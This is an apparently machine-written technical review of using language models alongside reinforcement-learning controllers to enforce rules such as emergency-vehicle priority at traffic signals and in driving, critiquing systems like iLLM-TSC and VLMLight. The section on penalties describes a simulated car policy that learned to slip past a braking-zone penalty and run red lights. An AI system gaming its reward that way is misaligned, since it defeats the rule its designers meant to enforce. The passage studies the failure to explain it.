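# Combining a language model's reasoning with a reinforcement-learning policy to enforce rules

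## Why a reward can leave a rule unlearned, and what a language model can add

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring a high total. Engineers use RL to build controllers for traffic signals, cars and robots. A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and can reason in words about a written rule and a description of a situation. Researchers have begun to combine the two, partly to enforce rules. A rule such as "stop at a red light" applies whether or not obeying it raises the reward, so a controller that learns only from reward may never learn the rule.

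### States, actions and the return

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*. At each step the controller is in a state $s$ (for a car, say, its speed and the colour of the next light) and takes an action $a$ (brake, hold speed, accelerate). The environment moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$ and returns a reward $r(s,a)$. The policy, written $\pi$, is the learned mapping from states to actions, or more exactly to a probability for each action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted return:

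$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\gamma^3 r_3+\cdots\bigr]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the runs that the policy produces. The discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. With $\gamma=0.99$ and one step per second, a penalty a minute away counts for about 55% as much as an immediate one.

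Only the reward $r$ enters the objective, so a written rule affects the trained policy only if some term of $r$ depends on the rule and training visits the states where that term makes a difference.

### How a rule goes missing

The simplest way a reward can fail to teach a rule is by leaving it out. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined reward functions from 19 publications on RL for driving. They repeat a warning from earlier safety research that leaving something out of the reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. If the reward covers progress but not the passengers, the car may well learn to accelerate and brake hard. Driving rewards also leave out most traffic law. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found that they cover mainly the basics, such as staying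 in lane, the speed limit and a minimum headway, with right of way and turning lanes in a few special scenarios. Their list does not include making way for an emergency vehicle. None of the work they reviewed strictly enforced even the speed limit. The penalty grew with the excess, so slight speeding brought only a small penalty.

The state can also omit information that a rule depends on. If the controller's observations don't distinguish an ambulance from a van, the policy can't act differently in the two cases, so a penalty for blocking ambulances is noise to the learner.

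Adding the rule to the reward raises the question of its price. Most of the rewards that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed simply add up terms for safety, progress, comfort and rules, which gives the rules no priority over the rest. The results can be bad. Knox and colleagues took nine reward functions for which they could do the arithmetic and compared two trips, one in which the car crashes halfway to its destination and one in which it never leaves its parking place. Seven of the nine gave the crash the higher total. (One of the nine came from work on a racing game, where real-world safety is beside the point.)

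Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find penalty weights that make an agent follow rules and still do its task. Their simulated agent had to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off lava 99% of the time and not running out of energy 99% of the time. They tried seven penalty weights per requirement, from 0.1 to 10 times the scale of the main reward, in every combination. With the marker requirement alone, every weight produced compliance. With the marker and lava requirements, 2 of 49 trained agents met both and still did the task well. With all three requirements, none of 343 did. Agents trained with low weights ignored the requirements, and those trained with high weights neglected the goal. Part of the difficulty probably came from the lava, which got in the way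 of the task, but rules worth enforcing usually interfere with the task too.

A rule can also go unlearned because the events that would teach it are rare. Liu and Feng (2024) formalize this problem in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*. Training a neural network means repeatedly estimating a gradient, the direction in which to change the network's parameters, by averaging over a batch of samples. Suppose that only the rare, critical samples contribute to this average. Let $p$ be the probability of a critical sample and $r=-\log_{10}p$ its rarity. If we also assume that the size of a sample's gradient does not depend on whether the sample is critical, the variance of the usual estimate is at least $10^{r}$ times the variance of an estimate that uses only critical samples. For an event that occurs once in a million samples, that is a factor of a million. The problem gets worse as the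 policy becomes safer, because it then meets fewer critical events to learn from.

Designers can stage rare events in a simulator. This is often a sensible approach, but it only works for rules that somebody thought of in advance, and the learner still has to break a rule to learn it. According to *Trial without Error* (2017), ordinary RL agents avoid catastrophic actions only after trying them. Even then, they may not avoid them reliably. In the paper's experiments with the video game Pong, an agent's probability of taking the catastrophic action still varied between one in a billion and 0.3 after it had mastered the game.

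### A penalty that the car learned to escape

The remaining failure is subtler, because the policy doesn't learn the rule even though it is in the reward and comes up all the time. Braoui, Bouali and Farhi (2026), in *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving*, trained a simulated car on a road with one lane each way, two signalled intersections and a pedestrian crossing without lights. The car's state is eight numbers: the passenger's current command, the car's speed, the speed limit, the gap to the car ahead, that car's relative speed, the distance to the next traffic light, the light's colour, and the distance to the nearest pedestrian who is crossing. Every second, the policy picks one of seven speed changes, from −3 to +3 metres per second.

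The initial reward penalised the car for failing to brake or stop within set distances of a red light or a crossing. This made the car stop too early, but when the researchers shortened the distances, it avoided the penalty and learned to break the rule. They do not explain how it avoided the penalty, but the time between decisions may explain it. A car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 10 metres between decisions and can slow by at most 3 metres per second at each one, so a short penalty zone may contain only one decision, or none.

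Knox and colleagues warn about this general fault, advising designers to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them". A penalty for not braking near a light targets a method of obeying the rule, whereas the outcome that matters is not crossing the line on red. Adding reward terms that hint at good behaviour is called reward shaping. Some forms, such as potential-based shaping, provably leave the best policy unchanged, but a braking zone drawn by hand has no such guarantee.

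The fix used no LLM. Whenever the light turns yellow or red, or the simulator detects a pedestrian, it places a virtual vehicle of zero length at the stop line. The car already had a reward term for following other cars safely, and that term now covers the stop line as well. It depends on the time to collision $\tau$, the gap divided by the closing speed, and for $\tau$ of two seconds or less it equals

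$$2\log\left(\frac{\tau}{2}\right)$$

and is zero above that. With natural logarithms the penalty is about 1.4 at one second and about 6 at a tenth of a second, and it grows without limit as the gap closes. The car has no zone boundary to slip past. Braoui and colleagues kept explicit amounts for the rule as well: a reward of 2 for stopping correctly, and a penalty of 10 for a violation or a needless stop.

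This system does use LLMs for other tasks, but the learned policy does the driving. One LLM classifies a passenger's spoken request as "drive faster", "drive more carefully" or "stop" and asks the passenger to confirm. Another decides whether the car's behaviour needs explaining, and a third writes the explanation. The request classifier got 32 of 33 test requests right and misclassified the other, a request to stop, as a request for comfort.

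So a person who understood the rule and had the light's colour available as a number fixed the fault with an old idea from traffic modelling. Any proposal to use an LLM for a rule like this one has to improve on that fix.

### Taking the rule out of the reward

There is a standard way to keep a rule from competing with everything else in a single sum. In a constrained Markov decision process the environment returns a second number at each step, the cost $c(s,a)$, and the learner has to keep its expected total below a limit $d$:

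$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi)\le d,\qquad\text{where}\quad J_c(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\bigl[\,c_0+\gamma c_1+\gamma^2 c_2+\cdots\bigr]$$

and $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$.

Roy and colleagues recommend yes-or-no costs, 1 if the forbidden thing happens and 0 otherwise. The designer can then state the limit as a frequency, which is far easier to think about than a penalty weight. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) notes that the limit must be on the same scale as the discounted sum. With $\gamma=0.99$, a violation at every step adds up to $1/(1-0.99)=100$, so a limit of $d=1$ allows a violation in roughly one step out of a hundred.

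A common way to solve the problem is to train on the penalised reward $r-\lambda c$ and let the algorithm find the price $\lambda$. After each round it updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\bigl(0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is a small step size. The price climbs while the policy is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare. This replaces the grid search over weights with something automatic.

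It does not handle rules that rarely apply, though, because the limit is on an average over all steps. If an ambulance is present in one step out of a thousand, a policy that blocks every ambulance violates the rule in 0.1% of steps, well within a 1% limit. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) said that the constrained methods of its day suited costs that the learner observes often, and that nobody had designed them for violations caused by rare events. A designer can instead require $c(s_t,a_t)\le d$ at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues say this is hard for a learner to satisfy and that designers often enforce it from outside, with a filter on the policy's actions.

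Both versions also assume that someone can write $c$. This is easy for a red light, because the simulator provides the light's colour. For "let an emergency vehicle through" or "do not block a doorway that people are using", $c$ has to determine whether the words apply to the current situation. This step, called grounding, is the strongest reason to use a language model.

### Where a language model can attach

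The LLM contributes knowledge that did not come from the controller's own training runs. Liu and Feng name language models, and vision-language models, which also take images as input, as one possible answer to rarity. They argue by analogy with human drivers, who typically learn in under a hundred hours and so cannot be relying on having seen every situation. They add that hallucination, a model's tendency to state false things fluently, needs more investigation. The damage a false statement does depends a good deal on where the LLM is placed in the system.

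| What the LLM does | When it runs | What selects the final action | What a wrong answer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the policy's action and can override it | During operation, at each checked decision | The LLM, if it objects | Replaces a good action, or lets a violation through |
| Chooses which controller acts | During operation, at each switch | The chosen controller | Leaves the wrong controller in charge until the next switch |
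| Translates the rule into a formal statement | Usually once, beforehand | The policy, within what a formal checker permits | Makes the checker enforce the wrong rule every time |
| Supplies a cost or reward | During training | The policy | Teaches the policy a wrong lesson that it keeps |
| Gives advice | Mostly during training | The policy | Misdirects learning, perhaps only for a while |

The cost-or-reward row covers two different practices. According to *Tutorial on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning for Wireless Networks* (2025), the LLM either judges behaviour or writes the reward function, which then runs without it. An engineer can read and test a written reward function before training starts. An LLM judge can handle cases that nobody coded for, but it adds computation during training and may give different answers to the same question. Advice is an even looser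 category. *MIRA* (2026) lists natural-language critiques of what the learner did as one form of guidance.

Published classifications divide the field differently. *The RL/LLM Taxonomy Tree* (Pternea, Singh and colleagues, 2024) sorts 24 studies that had appeared by the end of 2023 into three classes. RL4LLM (ten studies) uses RL to improve a language model. LLM4RL (ten studies) uses a language model to help train an RL controller, and the paper subdivides this class by whether the language model supplies the reward, the goals or the policy. In RL+LLM (four studies), a language model and an RL controller work together without either training the other.

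RL4LLM is not relevant to rule enforcement. Costs, rewards and advice given in training belong to LLM4RL. An LLM that checks actions or chooses between controllers fits the general definition of RL+LLM, but the studies in that class use an LLM to plan a sequence of skills that RL has already taught a robot or agent. *The Evolving Landscape of LLM- and VLM-Integrated Reinforcement Learning* (Schoepp, Jafaripour and colleagues, 2025) instead classifies methods by whether the language model serves as agent, planner or reward, and lists action advice among the open problems. Its overview table records which measures each method improved, including success rate, sample efficiency and interpretability, but does not include rule violations. Most of this literature aimed to make RL learn faster or generalise better, so evidence about rule compliance has to come from individual systems.

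### When the policy chooses the rule

In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* by Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), the LLM proposes rules and the RL policy chooses among them, which reverses the usual arrangement. The tasks involve allocating scarce resources, either by deciding when to issue a limited number of heat warnings or by deciding which mothers should wear one of a few monitoring devices after giving birth.

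At each step a program describes the state in words, and the LLM reasons about it and writes five candidate rules. In one heat-warning example, the rule was to issue a warning above a heat index of 105°F if three or more warnings remained; the index that day was 107, and four were left. A small neural network, the policy, compares the five rules with the numerical state and picks one. This network is the only part that learns. The LLM then turns the chosen rule into an action and writes an explanation. It also answers three yes-or-no questions about the rule: whether it is enough to predict the best action, whether it is detailed enough about how it applies to the current state, and whether it is compatible with the action taken. The share of yes answers is added to the reward as a bonus.

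Tec and colleagues trained their method for 2,000 steps with three random seeds in each of three environments. It earned more reward than an LLM reasoning alone, and more than PPO, a standard RL algorithm, trained for the same number of steps. When PPO was trained for 100,000 steps, it still earned less than their method on heat warnings but earned more in both device environments. Removing the learned selection made results worse, so the method depends on that selection as well as on the LLM's proposals. Removing the bonus for well-formed rules left the environment reward about the same but lowered the judge's explainability scores.

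These "rules" are strategies, however. The policy favours the ones that earn reward, so it would tend to choose a profitable candidate over a costly one that was legally required. The only real requirement in the setup is the budget, which applies at every step and goes into the prompt as a restriction on the allowed actions. The method is good evidence that RL can correct an LLM's judgement about what works. For a rule that must hold regardless of reward, either the LLM has to overrule the RL policy, or the rule has to be a fixed restriction like the budget instead of one of the candidates the policy chooses from.

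### What to measure

Whether any such system enforces a rule comes down to a few numbers, and papers often report other ones.

Rule compliance is the share of cases in which a controller obeyed a rule, out of all the cases where the rule applied. A controller that makes 10,000 decisions, meets an ambulance in 20 of them and blocks it every time has acted lawfully in 99.8% of its decisions, but its compliance with the ambulance rule is zero. Collision counts don't measure compliance either, because a car can run a red light on an empty road without hitting anyone. Braoui and colleagues report no collisions by the car in 25 test runs for each driving style, along with average speeds and following distances. They say the car respects traffic rules, and the virtual vehicle makes this plausible, but their result tables don't include the number of red lights run.

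Evaluations have to measure the loss of ordinary performance as well as compliance, because a car can obey every traffic light by never moving. Measuring this loss also exposes false alarms. If an LLM reports emergency vehicles that aren't there, it can still score perfectly on real ambulances, and its errors will show up only as longer queues for other traffic. The experiment by Roy and colleagues is a useful model because it counted an agent as a success only if it met the requirements and still did the task well.

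The last comparison is with a simple hand-coded rule that has the same information. If a program has already stated in the LLM's prompt that an ambulance is approaching from the north, one "if" statement could have acted on that fact faster and with the same answer every time. Comparing the LLM only with an RL policy that lacks it can exaggerate the LLM's benefit, because the policy's reward may never have encouraged it to follow the rule. The LLM adds something the "if" statement cannot when it has to work out whether the rule applies from a camera image, a vague description or a rule that nobody had coded, so a fair test has to include such cases.

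## An LLM that checks each decision of a traffic-signal controller

One way to add a rule to a trained controller is to have an LLM check every action before it takes effect. Pang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built iLLM-TSC, an early system of this kind, for a traffic signal. An RL policy proposes which directions get a green light, and GPT-4, an OpenAI model now several generations old, accepts the proposal or replaces it. The rule is that emergency vehicles go first.

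### The policy and its reviewer

The system controls a single four-way junction in SUMO, a traffic simulator. The signal controls eight movements, straight ahead and left from each of the four approaches. Right turns are always allowed. The signal has four phases, each a set of movements that can have green together without conflict. Every five seconds the policy picks the phase for the next five.

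The policy observes five values for each movement: the average speed, the share of the road that vehicles occupy, the queue's length in metres, the number of vehicles in the queue, and whether the movement has a green light. Its reward depends on the average waiting time. Neither the reward nor the observations distinguish an ambulance from other vehicles, so both omissions described in the previous section apply.

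Pang and colleagues trained the policy with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the standard RL algorithm that Tec and colleagues also used as a comparison. PPO trains two neural networks. One gives a probability for each phase, and the other predicts the return from the current state. After each action the algorithm computes the advantage, which is how much better things went than the second network predicted:

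$$A_t=r_{t+1}+\gamma\,v(s_{t+1})-v(s_t)$$

Here $v$ is the predicted return. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely. To keep one batch of experience from changing the policy too much, PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\bigr)\Bigr]$$

where $\rho_t$ is the action's new probability divided by its old one. Pang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 0.2. If a phase that had a probability of 0.30 turns out well, the objective rewards raising that probability to 0.36 and no further in that round.

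Once training is over, each decision goes as follows:

1. The policy reads its observations and proposes a phase.
2. A program describes the junction in words. The description covers which movements each phase serves, the occupancy and number of waiting cars for each movement, any movement with an emergency vehicle on it, and the proposed phase.
3. GPT-4 judges whether the proposal is reasonable, explains its judgement, and gives the number of the phase it recommends.
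4. A pattern-matching program looks for that number in the answer. If it can't find one, it asks again, up to three attempts in all.
5. The signal applies the phase that GPT-4 gave. After three unreadable answers, the policy's proposal stands.

GPT-4 makes the final decision at every step, and it accepts a proposal by repeating the proposal's number. The fallback in step 5 only catches badly formatted answers, so a wrong answer in the right format goes straight to the signal. The four available phases are conflict-free, which limits the damage because no answer can give crossing streams green at once. But a wrong answer can still delay an ambulance, and nothing in the algorithm enforces a minimum green time.

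### An ambulance and a missing reading

In the ambulance case, the policy proposes phase 0 because more vehicles have built up in the lanes it serves. GPT-4's prompt describes an emergency vehicle waiting on a movement that phase 0 does not serve. GPT-4 replaces the proposal with phase 2, which holds the other traffic and lets the vehicle through.

Pang and colleagues also wanted the LLM to cope with bad data, so they simulated an unreliable connection that lost 20% of the readings and added noise to the rest. In their example, the queue reading for one movement is missing, and the policy proposes phase 0, whose two movements have occupancies of only 6.9% and 17.5%. GPT-4 identifies the −1 in the data as the missing reading, finds 21 vehicles waiting on another movement, and switches to the phase that serves them.

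This is sensible, but the example may be easier than the general problem. A queue length of −1 is an obvious error code that ordinary software could also catch. According to the paper's formula, however, a lost reading becomes 0, which looks the same as an empty lane.

### Waiting times in simulation

Pang and colleagues compared iLLM-TSC with five other controllers. One gives each phase a fixed 25 seconds. SOTL uses simple rules to decide when to change phase. ADLight is another PPO controller. SARL-TSC is an RL controller that uses recent traffic history to cope with poor data and gives no priority to emergency vehicles.

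The remaining method, *EMVLight* (Su, Zhong and colleagues, 2022), does include emergency vehicles in its reward. It is designed for whole road networks, where it chooses the emergency vehicle's route while controlling the signals. Each signal's reward depends on where the vehicle is. Signals away from it are rewarded for evening out the density of traffic entering and leaving the junction, and those near it are also rewarded for getting the vehicle through. In their own simulations, Su and colleagues report cuts of up to 42.6% in emergency travel time and 23.5% in average travel time against existing methods. The comparison with iLLM-TSC uses a single junction, which offers no choice of route, so it leaves out much of what EMVLight was designed to do.

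Mean waiting times, in seconds, were:

| Controller | Emergency vehicles, full data | Emergency vehicles, lost data | Ordinary vehicles, full data | Ordinary vehicles, lost data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed timing | 40.5 | not listed | 22.6 | not listed |
| SOTL | 21.0 | 23.8 | 19.8 | 21.3 |
| ADLight | 17.0 | 22.0 | 18.6 | 20.6 |
| SARL-TSC | 31.0 | 36.0 | 14.3 | 18.8 |
| EMVLight | 10.0 | 13.0 | 17.4 | 21.1 |
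| iLLM-TSC | 11.5 | 9.5 | 16.4 | 17.0 |

With full data, emergency vehicles waited 63% less under iLLM-TSC than under SARL-TSC, the RL controller with the longest waits for them. They waited 32% less than under ADLight but slightly longer than under EMVLight. When data was lost, iLLM-TSC had the shortest waits for both kinds of vehicle.

Several percentages in the paper's text do not match its table. According to the table, ordinary vehicles waited 6% longer under EMVLight than under iLLM-TSC with full data, but the text gives 19.4%. Emergency vehicles waited 15% longer under iLLM-TSC than under EMVLight with full data, and the text gives 13%. With lost data, their wait was 27% shorter under iLLM-TSC, and the text gives 35%. The headline figure of 17.5% is correct, but it compares the waits of ordinary vehicles under iLLM-TSC and ADLight with lost data, so it is unrelated to the priority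 rule.

The emergency results probably rest on very few vehicles. Pang and colleagues don't report how many, or how many runs they did. With full data, all twelve of their average waiting and travel times for emergency vehicles are whole or half seconds, as they would be if each were an average over two vehicles. If there were only two, EMVLight's 1.5-second lead is three seconds in total. A small sample would also help explain the odd result that emergency vehicles waited less when data were missing, even though their trips took longer (92.0 seconds, against 80.5 with full data).

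Waiting time measures compliance only indirectly. A direct measure would count how often the signal gave an approaching emergency vehicle the next available green.

### Where the priority rule came from

Pang and colleagues tested how much the wording of the prompt mattered, using GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5. The shortest prompt contained the model's role, a description of the junction and the answer format. A second version added a chain of reasoning to follow: judge the proposal, explain the judgement and the benefits of each action, then give a final phase. The full version also added four "essential hints". Three are routine instructions, such as giving one unambiguous decision. The fourth is the rule to be enforced, that emergency vehicles have priority through intersections.

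The difference is clear in an example where an emergency vehicle is waiting to go straight from one approach. All three prompts mentioned the vehicle. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4 recognised that the vehicle was there but did not work out which phase would serve it, and it misjudged the congestion. With the reasoning steps added, it acknowledged the vehicle but still favoured the movement with the most cars, for efficiency. It put the emergency vehicle first only when given the hints.

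The rule that ambulances have priority is basic and surely appeared many times in GPT-4's training data, but GPT-4 didn't apply it until the prompt stated it. The task description seems to have mattered more than background knowledge, because GPT-4 was assessing a signal controller, whose usual purpose is to move as many cars as possible. A newer model might well infer the priority without being told, but an engineer who needs the rule to hold would be unwise to leave it out of the prompt.

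Fuller prompts also did better on average. For ordinary vehicles, adding the reasoning steps cut waiting by about 20% with GPT-3.5 and 15% with GPT-4, and adding the hints cut it by about 5% more. For emergency vehicles, GPT-3.5 did about 64% better with the full prompt than with the shortest one. The full prompt adds both the reasoning steps and the hints, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the priority line. GPT-4's behaviour in the illustrated case suggests that the line was decisive there, but we can't tell from one case how often it is.

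According to the project's code page, Traffic-Alpha's *iLLM-TSC*, the same prompt might also give different results with a different model, or after an update to the model behind the same interface. A city that relied on such a service would have to retest the rule after every update.

### The comparison with one line of code

By the time GPT-4 makes its decision, the prompt already contains the rule, the location of the emergency vehicle and a list of which movements each phase serves. An engineer could combine the three directly:

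$$a_t=\begin{cases}\text{the phase that serves } m & \text{if an emergency vehicle is on movement } m\\[2pt] \text{the policy's proposal} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This is the hand-coded comparison called for in the previous section, and it's close to what many cities do. Su and colleagues describe signal pre-emption as an established technique, in which a signal commonly extends its green until the emergency vehicle has passed. Its known weakness is that it delays everyone else.

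Pang and colleagues did not test such a rule. They also do not report results for their own policy without GPT-4, although Traffic-Alpha's code includes a script for evaluating the policy by itself. The closest substitute is ADLight, a separate controller. Every comparison therefore mixes at least two differences, because GPT-4 can reason and also receives a fact that most of the other controllers lack. That fact alone could account for the entire gain for the ambulance.

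The one-line rule would work poorly in some situations, such as when two ambulances are on conflicting approaches or when an ambulance's way is blocked beyond the junction. An LLM might handle these better, but the paper describes no test of them. Its evidence supports only the conclusion that an LLM can apply a given rule to a given fact.

*Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026) reviews systems in which large multimodal models interpret data and make decisions. For signal control as a whole, it recommends that verified controllers and accountable operators keep control of timing, hard constraints and fallback until matched comparisons and controlled operational trials justify giving the models more authority.

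### How often an override would be right

When a rule rarely applies, an LLM that checks every decision can introduce more errors than it corrects. Suppose, hypothetically, that an emergency vehicle is present in 1% of steps, that the policy would get all of those steps wrong, and that the LLM corrects 95% of them. In the other 99% of steps, the LLM wrongly overrides the policy 2% of the time. It would then make about two wrong overrides for every correction.

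In 10,000 decisions, the rule applies 100 times. The LLM makes 95 right overrides and misses 5 cases. It also makes 198 wrong overrides in the remaining 9,900 decisions, so the wrong ones outnumber the right ones by about two to one. In general, if the rule applies in a share $b$ of steps, the LLM catches a share $h$ of those, and it wrongly overrides a share $f$ of the rest, then the share of its overrides that are right is

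$$\frac{bh}{bh+(1-b)f}$$

which here is about 32%. Getting it to one half would require a false-override rate just below 1%. For nine overrides in ten to be right, the LLM could make only about one false override in every 940 ordinary decisions. The position is somewhat worse if the policy sometimes picks the ambulance's phase by luck, because then there are fewer errors to correct.

This calculation needs separate rates for misses and false alarms, because the two have very different effects when the rule applies once in a hundred steps. A single accuracy figure combines them. For example, *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (Karim, Shi and colleagues, 2025) mentions a system based on a small OpenAI model that detected and resolved traffic conflicts with 83% accuracy. Pang and colleagues don't report either error rate for GPT-4, or how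 many overrides it made.

Whether two wrong overrides for each right one is acceptable depends on how much harm the errors do. At one decision every five seconds, 198 wrong overrides in 10,000 decisions is about one every four minutes. Each might send a few seconds of green to the wrong queue, and any change of phase requires three seconds of yellow. Delaying an ambulance can be far worse. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that the chance of surviving an untreated cardiac arrest falls by 7 to 10% with every minute. A traffic authority could reasonably accept the extra queues if it had no better option.

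The program that writes the prompt already has data on whether an emergency vehicle is present, so it could call the LLM only when there is one or when a reading is missing, and leave all other decisions to the policy. VLMLight, the subject of the next section, uses a language model to decide when the learned controller may act.

### Merging onto a highway

The same arrangement has a counterpart in driving. Karim and colleagues describe a 2024 system by Yin, Xiong and Liu for areas where a ramp joins a highway. An RL policy proposes an action $a_t$ for a vehicle, and an LLM reviews it with the current situation and the relevant traffic rules in its prompt:

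$$\tilde a_t=\text{LLM\_Refine}(a_t,\ \text{Rules},\ s_t)$$

The vehicle then carries out the refined action $\tilde a_t$. Average speed was about 14% higher than with RL methods, and up to 22.1% higher in dense traffic.

Karim and colleagues discuss this system under traffic-rule compliance, but a gain in speed is not evidence of compliance. Vehicles can go faster because they merge more skilfully, or because they leave smaller gaps and yield less. To tell these apart, the experiment would have to count unsafe gaps or failures to yield. The base-rate problem is probably milder when merging than at the signal, since rules about yielding and following distance apply most of the time.

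Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Cascading Cooperative Multi-agent Framework for On-ramp Merging Control*, come closer to isolating what the LLM adds. Their system has an RL policy for each vehicle, a fine-tuned vision-language model that adjusts the actions of several vehicles together, and a third stage that uses a language model to revise the reward. They report the share of successful merges as they add each stage:

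| Stages in use | Light traffic | Medium traffic | Dense traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL policy alone | 72% | 65% | 57% |
| With the vision-language model | 79% | 75% | 63% |
| With reward revision as well | 89% | 81% | 72% |

The vision-language model adds between 6 and 10 percentage points, but a different RL method can produce as large a gain. Zhang and colleagues also tested MAPPO, a version of PPO for several cooperating agents, which uses no language model and reached 86%, 70% and 64% at the three traffic densities. It beat the two-stage system in light traffic and roughly matched it in dense traffic. The full system did better than MAPPO and had no collisions at any density, while MAPPO had a collision rate of 0.19 in dense traffic. As with Yin and colleagues' system, none of these figures measures violations of a traffic rule.

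### Checking the checker

The fallback in iLLM-TSC stops unreadable answers but not wrong ones, and two systems from 2026 respond to this weakness. Shi (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Traffic Signal Control with LSTM-Based Traffic State Prediction*, keeps the LLM's review of each action and adds a fixed filter after it. The system uses no RL. A neural network forecasts queues and waiting times, and a formula proposes the phase with the highest predicted demand. The LLM accepts, rejects or adjusts each proposal. The filter then checks the result against a minimum and maximum green time, the required yellow time, and the actions allowed when a pedestrian or an emergency vehicle is present.

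If the LLM asks for a green that is too long, the filter cuts it to the maximum. In other cases the filter can return to the original proposal, which is safe only if that proposal passes the same checks. Shi reports no violations after filtering in simulations with balanced traffic, a rush in one direction and a sudden surge. A working filter should produce that result however bad the LLM's advice is, so it is evidence about the filter. The number of recommendations the filter had to correct would be better evidence about the LLM.

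Even so, the division of labour is reasonable, because ordinary code enforces the emergency rule and the LLM only makes judgements about congestion, where a mistake causes delays. Formal checkers, covered in a later section, take this approach further by stating the rules in logic.

In *Virtual Traffic Police*, Wei, Wang and Yang (2026) would remove the LLM from individual decisions. They criticise Pang and colleagues' design by name, arguing that an LLM placed so close to the signal can still produce unsafe decisions. They add that controlling signal phases requires responses in under a second, while LLMs are relatively slow. Unlike a simulator, a real junction can't pause while an LLM produces one answer, or three, and Pang and colleagues give no response times.

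In Wei and colleagues' system, the LLM reads the time, place and type of an incident, such as a crash in a particular lane, and adjusts parameters of a conventional controller, such as how much traffic it assumes that lane can carry. The controller then works out the signal timings as usual. They tested this with two controllers in four simulated cases and report better traffic flow. A slow answer does little harm because a blocked lane usually stays blocked for a while, but a wrong answer distorts every decision until something corrects it. The design also suits some rules better than others, because a revised estimate of lane capacity can shift green time away from a blocked lane but can't encode the rule that an ambulance goes first.

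## An LLM that decides when the learned traffic-signal controller may act

*VLMLight* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the RL policy in control during ordinary traffic and takes control away from it when something unusual appears. An LLM only chooses which of two controllers makes the next decision. In iLLM-TSC, which several of the same researchers had also worked on, GPT-4 made the final decision every time. VLMLight also has to do its own grounding by finding the emergency vehicle in camera images, whereas the iLLM-TSC prompt already stated where the vehicle was.

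### One ambulance, step by step

Wang and colleagues simulate an ambulance approaching a real T-junction in Massy, France, from the west. They built their simulator on top of SUMO to render a camera view of each approach.

Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a vision-language model (VLM), writes a short description of each of the three views. Its instructions are to judge the congestion, to mention special vehicles "only if clearly visible" and not to speculate. The VLM reports the ambulance. This step takes 4.79 seconds on average at Massy, about half of the total decision time.

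An LLM then reads the descriptions, without seeing the images, and names either the routine controller or the reasoning agents. Its prompt reserves the reasoning agents for special vehicles and unusual conditions. Here it picks the reasoning agents in 0.77 seconds.

If the LLM had picked the routine controller, a policy trained with PPO would have chosen the phase. For each movement, that policy takes in seven numbers, such as vehicle flow, occupancy and whether the light is green, for the current step and the four before it. Its reward is the negative of the average queue length. Neither the numbers nor the reward depends on vehicle type, so this policy, like the one in iLLM-TSC, can't distinguish ambulances from other vehicles.

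Instead, three LLM agents work in turn, all running on Qwen2.5-72B. The first regroups the descriptions by signal phase, using a fixed list of the lanes each phase serves (2.24 seconds). The second plays a traffic police officer who must put confirmed emergency vehicles first and otherwise keep congestion down. It chooses phase 1 and explains why (1.21 seconds). The third confirms that phase 1 is available (0.34 seconds). Phase 1 turns green, and by the next step the ambulance has cleared the junction. The whole chain takes 9.35 seconds.

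If the planner picks an unavailable phase, the checking agent is supposed to substitute the available one closest to the planner's intent. After a set number of failed attempts, the RL policy decides.

Wang and colleagues write that the third agent verified compliance with emergency-priority rules. But its prompt defines a valid decision only as one on the list of available phases. If the planner had chosen an available phase that held the ambulance at a red light, the third agent would have had no basis for rejecting it.

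### Results at three junctions

The other two test sites are a large crossroads in Songdo, South Korea, with up to five lanes in each direction, and a cramped one in Yau Ma Tei, Hong Kong, where some turns are forbidden. Cameras recorded 30 minutes of traffic at each site. The first 20 minutes were used for training the RL policy and the last 10 for testing.

At Songdo, emergency vehicles waited 7.48 seconds on average, compared with about 22 seconds under the best RL controllers. In Hong Kong, their average wait fell from 5.17 to 2.17 seconds. The table gives average travel times in seconds, with the best RL result for each measure. The "language models only" column shows results for a version in which a VLM describes the scene and an LLM makes every decision, with no RL policy for routine traffic.

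| Junction | Vehicles | Best RL controller | Language models only | VLMLight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Songdo | All | 86.8 | 105.5 | 87.1 |
| Songdo | Emergency | 69.7 | 60.4 | 49.9 |
| Hong Kong | All | 38.1 | 62.5 | 39.8 |
| Hong Kong | Emergency | 33.2 | 27.8 | 13.5 |
| Massy | All | 57.7 | 81.2 | 60.8 |
| Massy | Emergency | 54.8 | 53.1 | 45.4 |

Emergency trips got shorter by 28% at Songdo, 59% in Hong Kong and 17% at Massy. Average travel time rose by 4.5% in Hong Kong and 5.4% at Massy. Wang and colleagues report that the negative effect on overall traffic was under 1% on all three datasets, but their own figures support that only for Songdo.

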